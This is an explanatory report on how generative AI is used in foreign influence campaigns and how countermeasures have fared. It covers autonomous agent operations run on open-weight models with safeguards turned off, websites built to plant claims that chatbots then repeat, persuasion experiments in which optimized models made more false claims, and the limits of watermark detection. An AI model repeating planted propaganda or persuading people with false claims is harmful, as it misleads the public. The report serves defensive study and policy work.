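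Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had released hundreds of AI agents built on open-weight Chinese models. With minimal human involvement, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The operators had usually turned off the models' safeguards, and because they ran the models themselves, no provider could monitor how they used them. Frenkel, Tan and Volz relied on security researchers and unnamed US officials, and described the campaigns as crude.

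Agents have now handled every stage of a real campaign. This comes close to what researchers call an AI swarm, a large group of agents that keep their own identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond. The evidence that agents can also learn from an audience and change its views over weeks comes from simulations.

Some operators now publish material for chatbots to find and repeat, a tactic that was not among the seven predictions. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages and have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. In a test of four chatbots published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues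 (2025) found that only 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attributed these answers to gaps in reliable coverage rather than successful manipulation.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true. Its test shows what can go wrong, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

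Newer cases show that AI tools do repeat planted claims. In October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants, a purpose that cheap text can serve even if no person reads it.

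### Content: more of it, about as persuasive as before

DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, provides the best evidence of how language models affect an operation's content, because its operators switched to one in September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Linvill and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after the switch. Daily output more than doubled, and the range of topics widened. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

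So the operators got more propaganda of roughly the same quality. With no similar site for comparison, the study cannot rule out that other changes at the same time caused some of the growth. Still, it is much closer to real conditions than an experiment in which researchers act as the propagandists.

The prediction that models would make messages more credible has partly come true. Editors published the Iranian operation's articles, and Darren Linvill, one of the researchers behind the DCWeekly study, credits AI with making the language feel authentic. By contrast, an article on the Burke Institute's site that OpenAI's models had not written called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. Other operators have good models but don't check the output. CopyCop, for example, has published articles with the AI prompts still in them.

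It is harder to judge whether propaganda has become more difficult to discover. A model can certainly replace copypasta. UNITED24 Media reports that in an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian Telegram channel, one prompt produced seven draft posts, and six X accounts published one each. But publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of each other exposed LKM's sites. Using a hosted model also creates a new way to get caught. OpenAI, for example, uncovered the Burke Institute by starting from its AI-generated posts.

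Investigators can only describe the operations they find, and those are probably sloppier than the ones they miss. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, analyzed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that the accounts were flooding the platform less and behaving more like people. If that is right, the low-quality campaigns in *Cheap Tricks* may not be representative of more skillful ones.

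### From the laboratory to the feed

Survey experiments have found larger effects than anyone has shown for a real campaign. The GPT-3 experiment that the 2023 report relied on had 8,221 American respondents and was published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. Of the respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read a real propaganda article and 43.5% of those who read one written by GPT-3.

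Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain and found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. The methods that worked best led the models to make more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

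Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, so giving everyone the same good argument full of facts works nearly as well. The 2023 report left open whether personalized propaganda would be worth the effort, and this result suggests that it usually isn't.

Chatbots can also change opinions about candidates. In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

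In all of these studies, the researchers paid participants for their attention. People scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post, and most do. Even when Chen and colleagues offered payment, fewer than 1% of the people who saw their ad had a conversation with the chatbot. If each of those people had shifted by five points, the average shift among everyone who saw the ad would still have been less than 0.05 points.

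Renée DiResta, who also co-wrote the 2023 report, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

Influence operations can at least get people's attention. Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media to Google searches. The stories came from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce the study by observing that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead aim to change what they talk about. A survey of whether readers agree with an article would not measure that effect.

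## Countermeasures at four stages, and how they have fared

A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute its text, and an audience that the text can influence. Goldstein and colleagues sorted 14 possible countermeasures by which of these four needs they target.

| Stage | What the propagandist needs | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Model construction | A model that writes realistic text | Detectable outputs; fact-sensitive models; "radioactive" data spread online; limits on data collection; controls on AI chips |
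| Model access | Reliable use of such a model | Stricter usage limits; new norms for releasing models; better security against theft |
| Dissemination | Accounts, sites and other channels | Cooperation between platforms and AI providers; proof of personhood; protection for public comment processes; provenance standards |
| Belief formation | People whom the text can sway | Media literacy campaigns; AI tools for readers |

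"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" judges each measure on four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build it. Social feasibility is whether the people who would have to act have the legal power and motive to do so, and can act without waiting for others. Downside risk covers harms such as censorship or the loss of anonymity, and impact is how much the measure would reduce the threat. Removing all AI-written text from the internet, for instance, would greatly reduce the threat but is impossible, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves little. No measure did well on all four criteria, and the paper endorses none.

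### Model construction

One idea was to make a model's output recognizable by training it on "radioactive" data. Researchers at Meta had shown that if they imperceptibly altered as little as 1% of a model's training images, they could later identify the pictures it produced. A developer might do the same with text, or a government or media company could scatter altered text across the web for future developers to collect unknowingly. Nobody knew whether this would work for text, and the paper discussing the idea raised strong ethical concerns about anyone secretly reshaping the internet on that scale.

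Leading AI companies have since adopted watermarking, which changes how a model picks its words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model writes one word at a time, and when several words would work equally well, it picks among them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

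Watermark detection works poorly on short posts. Suppose the key marks half of the candidate words at each step, and a watermarked model picks a marked word 65% of the time. In a passage with 200 free choices, ordinary text contains about 100 marked words, give or take 7. Watermarked text contains about 130, which would almost never happen by chance. In a post with 20 free choices, the expected counts are 10 and 13, and ordinary text reaches 13 or more about one time in eight. Detection is harder still in factual text, because often only one word is right.

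OpenAI's own tests show the same pattern. Its detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in 95% of passages twice as long, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words had changed. A standard post on X has room for only about 50 words. An investigator could pool many posts into a longer sample, but would first have to suspect that the accounts belong together.

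The detector's target false-positive rate was 1%, which is high for scanning a whole platform. If 10,000 of a million passages carry the watermark, the detector finds about 8,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,900 others. Even a correct flag shows only that someone used a model, and most people who write with one are not propagandists. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organizations use the detector.

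Before 2026, providers also had a commercial reason to avoid watermarks. Willison (2024) cites an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. The EU's AI Act has changed this by requiring providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems, with a deadline of December 2, 2026 for those already on the market. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

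About 190 organizations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. But the code excludes passages under 200 tokens, as the United Nations University points out, so it doesn't cover most of the comments and short posts that influence operations produce. Anthropic is introducing watermarks worldwide because it can't yet limit them by region, but OpenAI is turning them on by default only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, so an operator elsewhere still gets unmarked text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

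Watermarking also works only if whoever runs the model adds the mark. An operator with an open-weight model controls how it selects words and has no reason to add one. Watermarking is therefore most likely to be useful against propaganda in long articles from hosted models that nobody has rewritten or translated.

Goldstein and colleagues also considered making models more truthful, by having them search the web or rewarding correct answers in training. Models that seldom make things up would be less useful for crude hoaxes. But successful propaganda usually contains some truth, and the researchers warned that a truthful model might be more persuasive. The later persuasion experiments partly support this warning, since the most effective chatbots made the most factual claims, though more of those claims were false.

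In one of the campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, accounts of Chinese origin blamed new data centers for rising electricity prices. Americans argue about this anyway, and an accurate model could have written a case for either side. The accounts deceived readers about who was speaking, and making a model more accurate can't prevent that.

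The remaining proposals would have made large models harder to build. Privacy laws could limit what text developers collect from the web for training, but a law in one country has little effect on developers elsewhere. Governments could also restrict access to chips, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of advanced chips to China. Goldstein and colleagues expected such controls to slow the development of future models abroad, but noted that governments, which are often the most capable propagandists, might get around them. Chinese developers still released capable models, and the autonomous agents that operators in Iran, China and Israel deployed in 2026 ran on open-weight Chinese ones.

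### Model access

A provider can ask customers how they plan to use a model, accept only trusted institutions, cap the number of outputs or block certain requests. OpenAI at first made customers describe their purpose before using GPT-3, but later replaced this with a faster, more automated sign-up.

Goldstein and colleagues saw a collective action problem in customer screening. Each provider that screens its customers loses business, but the screening hinders propagandists only if other providers do it too. Otherwise, propagandists go to the least strict provider. Restricting access also shuts out legitimate users and concentrates power in a few companies.

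Providers now let almost anyone sign up and then look for misuse. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. Much of what these networks ask for, such as a translation or help with a website, is innocent in other contexts, so investigators look for patterns of behavior rather than single suspicious prompts.

The clearest evidence on what a refusal achieves comes from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used AI models it ran itself, especially Chinese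 ones.

Banned operators also come back. OpenAI's 2025 reports describe "recidivist" influence activity by the Russian operation Stop News and a group called STORM-2035. Another operation moved between providers. OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 under the name "A2Z", and Anthropic later exposed an operation by the same actor. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published the details.

A ban therefore inconveniences a determined operator but seldom ends a campaign. The information investigators gain from monitoring may do more good than the bans. Propagandists give ChatGPT their internal reports to edit, including material they would never post in public. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that such reports provide information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

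This benefit disappears when operators run their own models, because the provider then has nothing to investigate. An adequate open-weight model also limits how much monitoring can add to a propagandist's costs, as explained in the cost argument. Stricter enforcement may therefore push the more capable operators out of view. The rest stay on hosted models for convenience or because they haven't been caught yet.

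The 2023 report suggested that norms about releasing models might help. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, to give people time to study the risks, and had kept GPT-3 behind a paid service. Researchers who valued openness criticized both decisions. But a norm among some developers does not bind the others, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Better security at AI companies can keep a propagandist from stealing a private model, but that only matters if the private model is better for propaganda than the free ones.

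### Dissemination

Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said in 2024 that AI did not help propagandists with their main problem, distribution, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. OpenAI's later cases fit this. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the posting account's popularity seemed to matter most. Measures against fake accounts and networks should therefore work whether a person or a model writes the posts.

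AI providers could store their models' outputs and check them against suspicious posts sent by platforms. If a post matched, the provider could see what else the same customer had generated and help the platform find more accounts. Exact matching fails if the operator changes a few words, and looser matching sometimes flags the wrong person. The scheme also can't cover encrypted channels or platforms that don't want to take part.

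In the public record, companies cooperate more loosely, by publishing their findings and passing on leads. When OpenAI exposed the Israeli firm Stoic in May 2024, for example, Meta banned the firm from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* partly credits years of detailed reporting by platforms and independent researchers for that month's cases.

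Some of that outside expertise has since gone. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three institutions behind the 2023 report, shrank in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation, though Stanford denied that the observatory was closing. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Two months later Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, accusing it of censoring Americans. More of the work now falls to companies, which decide for themselves what to publish.

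#### Proof of personhood

Platforms could also make users prove that they are human, for example with a live video or an occasional test. This is meant for automated accounts, such as a bot that posts harmless remarks every few hours so that its rare political posts look natural. It would not stop a person from pasting in text that a model wrote. Goldstein and colleagues expected well-funded operators to hire people to pass the tests. They also worried that a fake account that passed would be more believable, and that honest users would lose their anonymity.

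There is more reason for such checks now that AI agents can open accounts with little human help. Fake accounts with Japanese phone numbers are expensive, which suggests that stricter checks raise costs. But an operator can usually buy numbers from a cheaper country, so a strict rule in one country helps only if the platform requires a local number or shows users where an account comes from.

Several US states, including California, require automated accounts to identify themselves as bots. A covert operator is unlikely to comply, and The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* argues that such laws offer little protection when nobody can reliably detect the bots. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which puts these laws at risk. Federal election rules cover candidates and their agents but not foreign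 governments or private firms abroad. A broader federal law would have to comply with the First Amendment, which strongly protects anonymous political speech.

The EU has gone further. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risk of manipulation every year and to give approved researchers access to data. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the AI Act requires that users be told when they are dealing with a chatbot and that publishers label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Propagandists can ignore the labeling rule as easily as an American bot law. The duties on platforms are more promising because regulators can identify and fine the companies involved.

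#### Public comments and provenance

Government agencies that invite public comments are an easy target, as the bot on Idaho's Medicaid proposal showed. Many US agencies assume that comments are genuine and never follow up on them. At some of these agencies, up to 30% of the people whose email addresses appeared on comments said they had not written those comments. A confirmation email could catch that kind of impersonation even when the text is convincing. But every extra step discourages real people from commenting, and officials who expect fakes may stop listening to the public. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has avoided recommending sweeping changes, partly because AI could help people take part.

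Provenance is verifiable information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file. This suits photographs, and OpenAI uses it for images along with an invisible watermark. But the record is attached to the file, not the words, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a post. Goldstein and colleagues thought that tracking raw text everywhere would require changing the internet's basic protocols.

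The lack of a provenance record also proves little, because uploading or editing an image can strip its metadata, as OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* explains. Provenance is more useful to photographers and newspapers proving their work is genuine than to investigators looking for propaganda. For text, only a watermark in the words themselves survives copying, and it works badly on short posts.

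### Belief formation

Measures at the first three stages reduce the supply of propaganda, but people may still want it. False stories can entertain people or raise their status within a political group, and checking them takes effort. Goldstein and colleagues therefore proposed two measures aimed at readers.

Media literacy campaigns teach people to judge what they read. The 2023 report cites an experiment in which such training made people in the United States and India better at telling mainstream news from false news. Checking a claim against other sources works no matter who wrote it, but lessons on spotting troll accounts are less durable because they often teach people to look for mistakes that models don't make, such as repetition. Operators also learn what the public looks for. When long dashes became known as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out.

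The main risk of public awareness campaigns is general distrust. People who are taught that any account could be a bot may dismiss whatever they disagree with, which is often what a propagandist wants. An experiment with Airbnb profiles suggests how this happens. Respondents trusted AI-written profiles as much as human-written ones until they learned that the set contained both. They then placed less trust in the profiles they believed were AI-written. Labels on AI-generated text could similarly reduce trust in honest writers who used a model for help.

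AI tools could do some of the checking for readers by finding better sources on a topic or explaining the flaws in an argument. There is some demand for this. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud, though recognizing a scam is easier than judging a political claim.

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Science*, had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, the participants had agreed to a long conversation, which committed believers may not seek out on their own.

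Simple verdicts seem to help less. DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *PNAS*, showed people ChatGPT's judgments of news headlines. The model correctly labeled most of the false ones, but seeing its judgments did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false. When it mislabeled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less.

Readers may come to rely too much on such tools, or choose ones that agree with them. The tools can also pass on propaganda, as they did with the planted video about a Texas Senate candidate. Checking a false article costs far more than generating it, but one check can serve many readers, so the cost matters less for a story that spreads widely than for thousands of posts that each reach a few people.
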